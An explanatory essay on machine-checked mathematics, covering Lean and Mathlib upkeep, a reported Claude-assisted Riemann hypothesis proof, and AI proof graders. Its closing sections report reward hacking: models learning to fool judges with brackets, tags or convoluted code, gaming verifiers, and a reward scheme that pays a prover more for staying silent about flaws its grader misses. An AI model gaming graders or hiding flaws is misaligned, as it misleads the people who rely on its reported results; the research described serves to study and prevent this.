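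Reusable definitions come mainly from Mathlib, which had more than 750 contributors in March 2026. In *Lean*, a talk given that month, de Moura (2026) said the library was fewer than 1,000 definitions short of covering modern research mathematics. Mathlib is free to use but costs money to develop. The Lean FRO lists a $10 million gift from Alex Gerko in July 2025, half for Mathlib and half for Lean itself. Tests of AI provers mostly avoid the work of writing new definitions. For its *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, the Lean FRO asks for problems that need at most about a page of setup beyond what Mathlib has.

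### Proofs that stop working

In November 2025, Timothy Chow copied AlphaProof's published proof of a 2018 Putnam competition problem into Lean and got an error. In the discussion Wieser had opened about the AlphaProof paper, another user explained that the tactic `field_simp` had changed substantially since the proof was written. When a tactic changes, the same commands may no longer produce a proof term, even though the theorem is still true. For much the same reason, Delta Lab AI's *Lean Refactor Arena*, a contest in shortening proofs, accepts only theorems whose text has stayed the same across several versions of Lean.

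Large formal proofs can need extensive repairs when the software they depend on changes. A single upgrade of the Fermat proof, from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 with the matching Mathlib, changed 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 of them needed individual attention. According to Claude's assessment, 31% of the code's bytes are in generated preambles meant to prevent such breakage by keeping each proof's context fixed.

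Wieser pointed Chow to the version of Lean that AlphaProof had used. Keeping the old version is the easiest way to maintain a proof, but old versions keep their bugs. Trail of Bits notes that the string-handling fault behind the joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem affected every stable release up to 4.33.1. An owner who only wants the certificate could build the proof with the old Lean and recheck the exported proof terms with an up-to-date kernel, which doesn't run tactics. Anyone who wants to combine the proof with newer mathematics has to upgrade it.

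Formal proofs are also easier to revise. De Moura quotes Tao on a result that contained the constant 12, which a later paper improved to 11. Tao's team changed the number in the main theorem and ran Lean again, and about 90% of the code still worked. Lean flagged the parts that didn't, whereas an author revising a written proof has to find them by rereading.

Mathlib's maintainers take over the upkeep of every proof they admit, so they choose carefully. By mid-2026 they had more than 2,600 proposed changes waiting. Their rules also require people who submit AI-written material to understand all of it, which would be very hard with 13 million lines. More than 900 of the Fermat files exceed Mathlib's length limit, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Hariharan and colleagues found that cutting Gauss's code from 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than generating the proof. AI can help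 with some of this work. De Moura describes how Claude reorganised more than 10,000 lines across Mathlib.

### Has the cost gone, or moved?

Anthropic argues that it is now possible to formalize large parts of mathematics, and that doing so would expose errors in published work and reduce the burden on referees. After reviewing the Fermat proof, Buzzard agreed that formalization tools will reduce that burden, and added that checking AI-generated mathematics currently takes people a great deal of work.

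De Moura thinks the bottleneck is shifting from writing proofs to reading formal statements, which people still have to do. A commenter on Cook's post similarly says that deciding what a program should guarantee was always the expensive part of software. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports Buzzard's complaint at the Royal Society in October 2026 that the AI laboratories do only part of the job. They had published papers that people could hardly follow, with Lean code that didn't always match the papers.

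The evidence supports the optimists about translating proofs. Work that would have taken years now takes days, and for Fermat's Last Theorem little review remained. Reading the sphere packing definitions takes no longer than it did in 2024; it only seems slow because the proof now takes so little time. AI may even make this reading slightly easier, since a person can test a definition by having a prover derive its consequences within minutes. Tidying and maintenance do take more work than before, because AI produces so much more code. That matters to people who want a library or an explanation, and much less to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true.

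### One hour of review, or 80 million

With the five costs as separate terms, the total is

$$C = D + M(s+r) + Pt + Nk.$$

Here *D* is the cost of definitions. Each of the *M* statements costs *s* to write and *r* to review, each of the *P* existing proofs costs *t* to translate, and each of the *N* checker runs costs *k*.

If an expert spends one hour reviewing a statement and a solver then makes a million attempts to prove it, the review takes 3.6 milliseconds of expert time per attempt, or a hundredth of a cent at $100 an hour. This low cost per attempt made it practical for human experts to translate the 2024 Olympiad problems by hand, as each translation was used for days of search.

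If experts had to review all 80 million of AlphaProof's training statements for an hour each, the work would take 40,000 people a year, at 2,000 working hours each, and cost $8 billion. At the same pace, the 3,500 or so statements that experts wrote would take less than two person-years. AlphaProof could learn from the rest only because training tolerates bad translations, which makes *r* practically zero.

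There are also no proofs to translate, so training takes only *Ms*, *Nk* and the computing for AlphaProof's own search. All of that is machine time, so money and hardware limit training as long as the definitions exist. In 2024 they didn't exist for Olympiad geometry, so AlphaProof could hardly train on it.

Certifying one theorem is the opposite case. *M* is 1 and *N* is a handful of runs, so in 2024 the cost of translating the proof, *t*, was usually the obstacle. That cost has fallen so far that the limits are now the definitions the statement needs and the time of someone competent to read them. Upkeep is also a limit if people want to keep using the result.

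Go requires almost none of this work. One short set of scoring rules covered every game that AlphaGo Zero played, and a game finished in 2017 still has the same winner under those rules today. In mathematics, each new theorem has its own condition for success, which somebody has to write in Lean and somebody has to read before relying on the result.

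## From olympiad problems to research mathematics

An Olympiad problem has a known solution, short enough for a good student to write down in an afternoon. In a research problem, the statement to be proved may be false, or proving it may need mathematics that nobody has developed yet. This makes research problems far harder to solve, but a proof checker verifies both kinds of proof in almost the same way.

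The largest test of this so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude. It consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no written proof. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, forecasters a week earlier had still expected a proof in about 2035.

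### A statement that was three years old

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For complex numbers *s* with real part above 1, it is

$$\zeta(s)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{n^s}=\prod_{p\text{ prime}}\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}.$$

The product on the right runs over the primes, so the function carries information about them. It extends to every other complex number except *s* = 1, and it is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part ½.

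This limits how unevenly the primes can be spread. If π(*x*) is the number of primes up to *x*, and li(*x*) is the standard estimate of that number, the hypothesis implies that for every *x* ≥ 2,657

$$|\pi(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)|<\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\log x}{8\pi}.$$

Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that there are 78,498 primes up to one million and that the estimate is about 78,627. The error is 129, within the bound of about 550.

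Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is short:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if zeta is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is there because zeta is undefined at 1, but Mathlib gives it a default value there, about −0.98. Since that value isn't zero, the condition is redundant.

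A reader also has to know that `riemannZeta` is the right function. A contributor to Mathlib added the definition above in 2023, along with proofs that the function equals the usual series when the real part of *s* is above 1 and that it is differentiable everywhere except at *s* = 1. Only one complex function has both properties, so a reader doesn't have to study how Mathlib constructs it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the wider project, which also covers the related L-functions.

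Kevin Buzzard worries that in contests a team can choose how to state its own problem. That worry doesn't apply here, because the statement had been public for three years and number theorists had looked at it before anyone had a proof.

### Two days of checking

When the files appeared, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* expected the checks to take weeks. The Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement the next day. As quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of a more detailed check, which went roughly like this:

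1. **Compile the files.** A Lean project records exactly which versions of Lean and Mathlib it uses, so that, as the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* explains, other people can compile it independently. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors. Dozens of people did the same, TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho* reports, and got the same proof file. It has 61,570,595,788 bytes, according to Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann*. A rebuild on a machine with no network connection matched it byte for byte.

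2. **Compare the statements.** Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem is exactly Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. Sutherland also tested whether the proof would yield a different statement that mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

3. **List the axioms.** The five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nothing they rely on contains a `sorry` or an extra axiom that quietly assumes the hypothesis.

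4. **Run several checkers on an exported copy.** Lean source files can run code of their own while they compile. The export is inert data, so it can't interfere with the program that reads it.

The export doesn't protect against a definition that exploits a fault in a kernel, like the one behind the false Collatz disproof, because the definition would still be in the file. That is why several kernels were needed:

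| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Accepted every module separately; two further checks were still running on 22 November |
| nanoda | Accepted the complete export |
| con-leche | Accepted the complete export, and confirmed that it proves the five intended theorems |
| con-ron | Among the checkers that the joint statement lists |
| lean4lean | Accepted every module, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computation |

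ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports the official kernel's unfinished runs. It also credits nanoda with a formal proof of soundness, but con-leche and con-ron are the kernels that have one. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports the lean4lean result and gives running times of 27 minutes 42 seconds for nanoda and 3 minutes 15 seconds for con-leche. Those times look short, because on the Lean Kernel Arena test site the two kernels take 16 and 17 minutes for Mathlib alone, which has roughly an eighth as many lines. Sutherland may have used many processor cores at once, or the outlet may have mistaken hours and minutes for minutes and seconds.

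Claude helped to find the proof and also wrote the checker con-leche, of which con-ron is a translation, so a sceptic could reasonably discount both checkers. The other three, nanoda, lean4lean and the official kernel, all accepted the modules. People wrote these three separately, although lean4lean borrows some of the official code.

The joint statement covers the classical Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland's five theorems also include the generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and used to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ... Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

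### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Alpöge released only the Lean code because a written version would have been unreadable. Several outlets reported a machine-written draft of more than 250,000 pages, but IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says Alpöge later apologised for a joke about that figure, so it is best not to rely on the number. Alpöge also admitted not yet being an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and warned that the summary of them "might make zero sense".

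The starting point, at least, is familiar. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new proof of an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, in which the task is to bound the number of points on a curve over a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every one of those points, and zero several times over, in the sense in which *x*³ is zero three times at 0. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. If it has *M* zeros at each of *N* points, then

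$$MN \le D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \le \frac{D}{M}.$$

The more repeats Stepanov could force without raising the degree too much, the better the bound. But repeated zeros depend on derivatives, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. According to the announcement that thezvi quotes, the new proof replaces the repeats with a long chain of theta lifts, which are transformations between highly symmetric functions. For a weighted count of the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, which would be a thousand lifts when *X* is a million.

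Alpöge expected others to simplify the argument massively, "likely immediately". Five days later, on 25 November, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than half a percent of the original 17 million. Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed this version as well. It is slightly shorter than the first complete formalization of the eight-dimensional sphere packing proof. The theorem's difficulty therefore explains little of the original proof's length.

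At 40 lines to the page, the 76,000 lines of code would fill 1,900 pages. Rubinstein has published a draft that explains the mathematics to other specialists. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted by ENTER.CO, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet.

### Two results that used Lean differently

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used its quantum version for decades without a rigorous proof that such a theory exists in four dimensions. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that it does. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, proving that the theory's lightest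 particle has a mass above zero (the "mass gap"), was still open in late November.

A committee makes more sense here than for the Riemann hypothesis. To say that a quantum field theory exists, one first has to specify what counts as one, which mathematicians do with a list of required properties. If the list is written carelessly, a theory in which nothing ever interacts can satisfy it. A kernel would accept that theory as an example, and only someone who knows the physics would object that it was the wrong one.

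The problem of matrix multiplication can be stated without such a specialist. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers by the school method takes about *n*³ operations, and researchers had brought the exponent down to about 2.37. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release reduced it to 2.25. For *n* = 10,000, the school method takes about a trillion operations and the new method about a billion, before a constant factor that may be enormous. Outside researchers have since re-proved the result.

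On 24 November OpenAI added a proof that no method can do better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that OpenAI formalized the exponent in Lean. The formalization is more valuable for this lower bound than for the upper bound, which comes with a method that people can examine. The lower bound is a claim about every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Many researchers had also expected the exponent to be 2, and people tend to see errors in proofs of things they don't believe.

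Most of OpenAI's autumn results came without formal proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counts 372 solved problems in the 6 October release, 127 of them with machine-checkable code. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and did not say which ones it had failed to solve. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the release's 722 manuscripts, all from the group without Lean proofs.

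### Did Lean's verdicts train these models?

For AlphaProof the answer is yes, and Hubert and colleagues published the details. For the systems behind the 2026 results, outsiders don't know.

IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge's announcement did not say which version of Claude was involved. Later coverage calls it an internal version. OpenAI attributes its October results to one unreleased model. It has described part of the prompt, reported an average computing time of about three hours per solution, and published the model's reasoning for ten problems. None of this shows how either company trained its model or whether the training involved a proof checker.

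OpenAI formalized its Navier–Stokes proof only after its model had found it. Alpöge dates the last mathematical step to 16 November, four days before the release. This order suggests that the models reasoned mainly in ordinary mathematical language and that Lean was used afterward to certify the result, whereas AlphaProof tried every step in Lean as it searched. But the models could still have learned some of their skill from Lean's checks months earlier.

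The proof doesn't show how the model learned to produce it, and that missing information matters for one popular inference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development whom thezvi quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". If the model was trained mostly on Lean's verdicts, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be strong evidence for this. If its skill came mostly from human text and human grading, the proof would be evidence for something else, perhaps something broader.

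### What the kernel treats as equal

Lean's logic includes a rule called proof irrelevance, under which any two proofs of the same proposition are equal. Lean therefore treats the 17-million-line proof and the 76,000-line proof as the same object, and it would treat a two-page proof that made the theorem obvious the same way. Mathematicians would much prefer the two-page proof, but the kernel can't rank it above the others. The rule is sensible, since a theorem's truth shouldn't depend on which proof someone used, but it means that no improvement to the kernel would help to find better explanations.

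A proof checker also can't measure the value of a question or a definition. AlphaGeometry trained on theorems generated from random figures, and few of them would interest a geometer, even though they are correct. Mathematicians don't count 1 as a prime, because if they did, every number would have endless prime factorizations (6 = 2 × 3 = 1 × 2 × 3, and so on) and many theorems would need an exception. Lean would accept a definition that included 1. Mathematicians chose to exclude it because that led to better theorems, which they could only find out by working with the definition.

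A Lean proof shows which axioms a theorem depends on, but not whose ideas made the proof possible. Douglas and colleagues accepted the Yang–Mills proof but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it rests on. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that, in the Navier–Stokes case, Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of copying an approach that he and Alpöge had developed, and OpenAI denied having had any access to their work. Checking the proof in Lean cannot show which account is true.

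Mathematicians haven't agreed on rules for crediting AI. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI in April 2026 and 25% in August, with 6% crediting it with a substantial research contribution. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses, reserves credit for people. But Anthropic lists Claude as an author, and OpenAI signs papers as a company, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided whether Alpöge qualifies.

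### The Fields medallists' objection

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medallists in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but object that AI companies use famous problems as a benchmark, while for mathematicians solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. By early October, 28 medallists and more than 8,000 other people had signed the declaration.

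Mathematicians have a serious argument, beyond defending their profession, against companies using open problems to test their models. Nobody had a practical need to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true, but the problem was valuable because people trying to prove it had to invent new mathematics. Ernst Kummer's attempts in the nineteenth century, for example, helped to found algebraic number theory. Solving a hard problem was a good measure of understanding as long as nobody could solve it without understanding, but it stops being one when a system can. Publishing the answer also permanently removes most of the problem's power to attract people. A company that solves an open problem to show that its model has improved therefore uses up something that belonged to everyone.

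This objection gets stronger as proof checking improves. If AI proofs were unreliable, mathematicians would have to work through them to find out whether they were right, and would learn the ideas along the way. Once a kernel has verified a proof, they no longer have that incentive. The medallists also say that the processes that lead to insight "invariably take time and are based on human interaction", and a student who can get instant answers to every practice problem spends little time on them and rarely discusses them with other people.

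There are early signs of the harm they describe. The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) reports that some researchers no longer list open questions at the end of their papers, for fear that bots will collect them, and that others publish prematurely to avoid being beaten by AI. Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis, despite knowing it had gaps, because Alpöge's announcement had come first.

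Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before. Mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups, though its proof runs to thousands of pages written over several decades, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret an AI proof, and sees nothing wrong with that. The comparison is imperfect because each part of the classification had an author who understood it, whereas Claude was the only one mathematicians could ask about parts of the Riemann proof.

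Another reply is that mathematicians had themselves mixed up the two goals. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the residue of mathematical work and argues that the economics of the field wrongly treated them as its product long before AI. Jobs and prizes go to people who prove things. In 2000 the Clay Institute offered prizes for solving seven problems, which gave AI companies a very clear list of targets. This reply doesn't refute the medallists, but if it is right, mathematicians can supply part of the remedy by changing what they reward.

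### Thirty-two problems in six months

In early December 2026, LessWrong author djbinder reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in mathematical papers had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

Papers had repeatedly discussed the ranked problems without solving them, which counts against the common suspicion that AI companies pick obscure problems that were easy all along. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so the count does not support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

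The count does not address the medallists' argument, though. They had already granted that AI can solve famous problems, and the count measures only what they call a proxy. If anything, it strengthens their case by showing how quickly the stock of famous problems is shrinking. It does not measure how many of the 32 solutions have taught anybody something, which is much harder to count.

Still, a bare answer can be useful. Leonhard Euler listed 65 whole numbers, the largest of them 1,848, that cannot be written as *ab* + *bc* + *ca* with *a*, *b* and *c* different positive whole numbers. (The number 11 is not on the list, because 11 = 1×2 + 2×3 + 3×1.) In 1973 Peter Weinberger proved that the list is complete if the generalized Riemann hypothesis holds. The hypothesis now has a proof for the L-functions that this argument needs, so Euler's list is complete. The same goes for many other theorems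 that mathematicians had proved on that condition. They understood those arguments but did not know whether the hypothesis was true, and a proof accepted by a kernel is enough to tell them.

Number theorists hoped that a proof would reveal connections between branches of mathematics. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told Scientific American that it would complete a partly known dictionary between them, provided it was correct and people understood it.

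## Supervising proofs without a formal checker

At the 2025 Olympiad, two AI systems wrote proofs in ordinary language, which people could read but no proof checker had examined. They scored higher than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had in 2024. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, arrived sixteen months later as Lean code that hardly anyone could read.

### Gold medals in ordinary language

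Luong and Lockhart report that an advanced version of Google's Gemini, running in a mode called Deep Think, solved five of the six problems. It worked from the official problem text within the contestants' time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators marked its proofs by the criteria they used for students and gave it 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal.

An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35, without tools or internet access. According to Scientific American, three former Olympiad medallists graded its proofs. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports that Thang Luong, who co-wrote Google's announcement, objected that OpenAI had not used the official marking guidelines. The guidelines mainly determine how many points to deduct for a gap, so they matter less for complete solutions. OpenAI also published its proofs for anyone to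 check.

Two other companies attempted the same problems in Lean. ByteDance Seed (2025) announced that its Seed-Prover earned 30 points. The start-up Harmonic describes its system in *Aristotle* (2025).

| System | Language of the proofs | Result | Time | Who or what checked the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think | Ordinary | 35 points | Contest limit | Olympiad coordinators |
| OpenAI's model | Ordinary | 35 points | Contest limit | Three former medallists |
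| Seed-Prover | Lean, except geometry | 30 points | Three days | Lean and a geometry engine; the organisers certified the score |
| Aristotle | Lean, except geometry | Five problems solved | Announced on 28 July | Lean and a geometry engine |

People translated the problems by hand for both Lean systems. Seed-Prover's geometry engine needed two seconds for Problem 2, but the proofs of Problems 3 and 4 took three days each and ran to 2,000 and 4,000 lines. Seed-Prover finished Problem 1 only after four more days, with another 4,000 lines. By the deadline it had found the right construction for that problem but no full proof, which earned two points but would have earned none if checked by Lean.

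Problem 1 shows how formal proof can make a simple step difficult. It concerns lines through points in a triangle, and a typical human solution uses the fact that a line crosses at most two of the triangle's sides. Any reader will accept this from a sketch, but it is awkward to state and prove in Lean. Aristotle found a different, more algebraic argument.

The gold medals were a smaller advance than they seemed. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and none of the four systems solved the sixth. Formal provers also got faster. By December 2025, a new version of Seed-Prover could prove the first five problems in 16.5 hours, according to AASTOCKS's *ByteDance Launches Seed Prover 1.5 Model for Formal Mathematical Reasoning*.

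In 2026 the Olympiad's organisers gave full marks to systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu, a score that only seven of the 666 contestants achieved, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026). An investor announced perfect scores for four more models. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that AI agents based on Claude had graded those four.

Human markers can certify six solutions but can't supervise millions of training attempts. Google says it trained Gemini by reinforcement learning on data that included theorem proving, and gave it a collection of good solutions and some general hints. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying the company had not used a narrow method built for the task. Neither company explained what scored the proofs during training.

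### A grader that learns from experts' marks

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did explain its method. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, replace Lean with a model grader, an AI model that scores proofs written in ordinary language. The grader reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults it finds, and gives one of three scores:

- **1** for a complete and rigorous proof
- **0.5** for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or leaves out details
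- **0** for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

To train the grader, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs for them. Mathematicians scored a sample of these proofs, and Shao's team trained the grader on that sample. Its reward for each proof was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s*′ was the grader's score and *s* was the mathematicians' score.

This reward depends only on the score, so a grader could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score for an invented fault. To prevent this, experts also rated the grader's written criticisms, and Shao and colleagues trained a second grader on those ratings to judge whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating, so an invented fault lowers the reward even when the score is right. The first grader's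 scores stayed as accurate as before, and the average rating of its criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though these ratings came from the second grader rather than from experts.

Checking a criticism is easier than finding a fault, much as multiplying Cole's two factors was easier than finding them. But the second grader reviews only the criticisms that the first grader makes, so it does not check any false step that the first grader overlooks.

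### How the prover learns from the scores

The prover starts as a copy of the trained grader. For each problem it writes a proof, followed by an assessment of that proof with a score of its own. If both are in the required format, its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1-|s'-s|\bigr)\,m,$$

where *s* is now the grader's score for the proof, *s*′ is the prover's score for its own work, and *m* is the rating of its self-assessment. Shao and colleagues added the second term because the prover tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the grader could easily find flaws in them. With the best possible rating, *m* = 1, the rewards include:

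| Grader's score | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

A prover that fails gets a higher reward if it admits the failure, and a prover that succeeds gets a higher reward still. But the second row shows that the reward favours honesty only about flaws that the grader detects. If the grader misses a fatal flaw in the proof, the prover gets 0.76 for reporting it and 1 for keeping quiet.

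As the prover improves, its mistakes get harder to spot, so the grader needs new training examples too. At first experts labelled these examples with help from the grader's criticisms. Shao and colleagues later automated the work. The grader reads each new proof many times, and the second grader votes on every fault the first one reports. If the votes uphold enough of the harshest criticisms, the proof gets the low score that came with them. If no reported fault is upheld, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are thrown away. In the last two rounds of training this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

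Checking a proof repeatedly helps catch errors that the grader detects only some of the time. For its hardest contest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 keeps revising a pool of proofs until one passes 64 checks. If each check had an independent 5% chance of catching an error, all 64 would miss it about 4% of the time, and at 1% they would miss it more than half the time. A kind of error that the grader never detects would pass any number of checks, and the flawed proof would then be used to train the grader as an example of a perfect one.

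The finished system solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts marked these proofs. The method therefore relies on human judgement for the scoring rules, the marks for proofs, the ratings of criticisms, the spot checks and the final assessment, but most of the training runs without it.

### How often graders and experts agree

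The best published agreement between an automatic grader and human experts looks very high. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares the two on 840 solutions by 14 AI models. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones, out of a maximum of 1.

Those correlations are between averages over 30 problems per model, though, and averaging hides mistakes. If a grader were typically off by two points on each solution, in random directions, the average would be off by only about 0.4 points. Such a grader could rank models well and still be unreliable on any one proof. The paper recommends human checks for individual results. The most common disagreements were over whether a solution was incorrect or deserved partial credit.

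Models look less reliable in studies of individual grades. *RefGrader* (2025) found that models marking a proof in one pass, on a scale from 0 to 7, were poor at predicting its real score. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on 87% of their marks for the quality of students' solutions. The model agreed with the graduates on 67% and with the undergraduates on 63%. On one late part of a problem, which built on earlier parts, the model's agreement with the graduates fell to 33%.

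The model in that study often identified a real mistake, but it graded the mistake more harshly and flagged skipped steps that the course allowed. When two assistants disagreed, by contrast, it was often because one had missed an error.

*GTBench* (2026), a test on graduate-level graph theory, reports agreement as kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa between the model grader and human experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.64. Some pairs of experts agreed no more closely, and one pair's kappa fell from 0.77 to 0.48 when they marked answers that included step-by-step reasoning. On one topic, the experts attributed the errors to invented claims, while the grader attributed them to a wrong choice of method. The paper suggests that the grader had trouble spotting subtle mistakes in definitions.

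Expert grading is therefore an imperfect standard. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) planted subtle errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Human markers' scores for these solutions differed by more than one point 15% of the time.

### Learning to please the grader

Random grading errors mostly slow training, because they cancel out over many examples. Consistent errors do more harm, since the prover can learn to write proofs that trigger them.

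*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment on school-level word problems. Researchers first trained a model with an automatic check of its final answers, then repeated the experiment with a small language model as the judge. The judge's scores soon rose sharply, but accuracy on the test problems peaked early. The model had learned to fool the judge by filling its answers with brackets and web-page tags. Two kinds of penalty on how training changed the model prevented the worst of this, and with one of them a weaker judge did as well as a stronger judge without it.

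Similarly, outside mathematics, an AI agent training on the tasks in *Gaia2* (2026) learned to insert increasingly complicated code into its answers until the judge passed them by mistake. Adding a style check stopped this behavior.

Models can also exploit judges that aren't language models. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a given table. The automatic verifier checks only the last pair. It never rejects a correct answer, but a model can earn full reward by translating the sixth digit and writing anything for the other five. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models trained on logic puzzles found answers that met the verifier's criteria without doing the reasoning the puzzles were meant to require.

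None of these experiments involved long Olympiad proofs, and the word-problem judge was very small. Shao and colleagues report no such collapse. Their grader also kept training on the prover's latest work, so any one trick should soon stop working. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit, so that developers can screen the judge before training starts.

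### Two supervisors, five conditions

On the five conditions for supervising a stronger solver, proof checkers and model graders have almost opposite strengths:

| Condition | Proof checker | Model grader |
|---|---|---|
| Exact task | Needs a faithful formal statement | Reads the problem as printed |
| Verdict independent of skill | Yes | No, it has to recognise each error |
| Cheap verdicts | One run is enough | One reading is cheap, but a dependable verdict may take dozens |
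| Withstands the solver | Except for bugs in the software | Except for any error it makes consistently |
| Some attempts succeed | Gives no credit for a near miss | Can give half marks |

A model grader has a large advantage because it can start at once, without a translation into Lean. The blog Lemmata reports that Google DeepMind's team apparently took more than a day to state Problem 5 of 2024, about the snail and the monsters, in Lean.

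The difference in robustness is harder to make up. Lean has had faults that AI systems could exploit, but each was a programming mistake that developers could find and fix for all future proofs. Gaia2's developers added a style check that stopped one way of confusing the judge, but it didn't guarantee that other ways would fail. A model grader may also miss the same errors as the prover, which is quite likely in DeepSeek's design because the prover starts as a copy of the grader.

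Partial credit also has a drawback. A prover that gets 0.5 for an argument with missing details may learn from an attempt that Lean would reject outright, but it may also learn to write vague arguments because they earn reward.

### Letting ordinary reasoning guide the Lean proof
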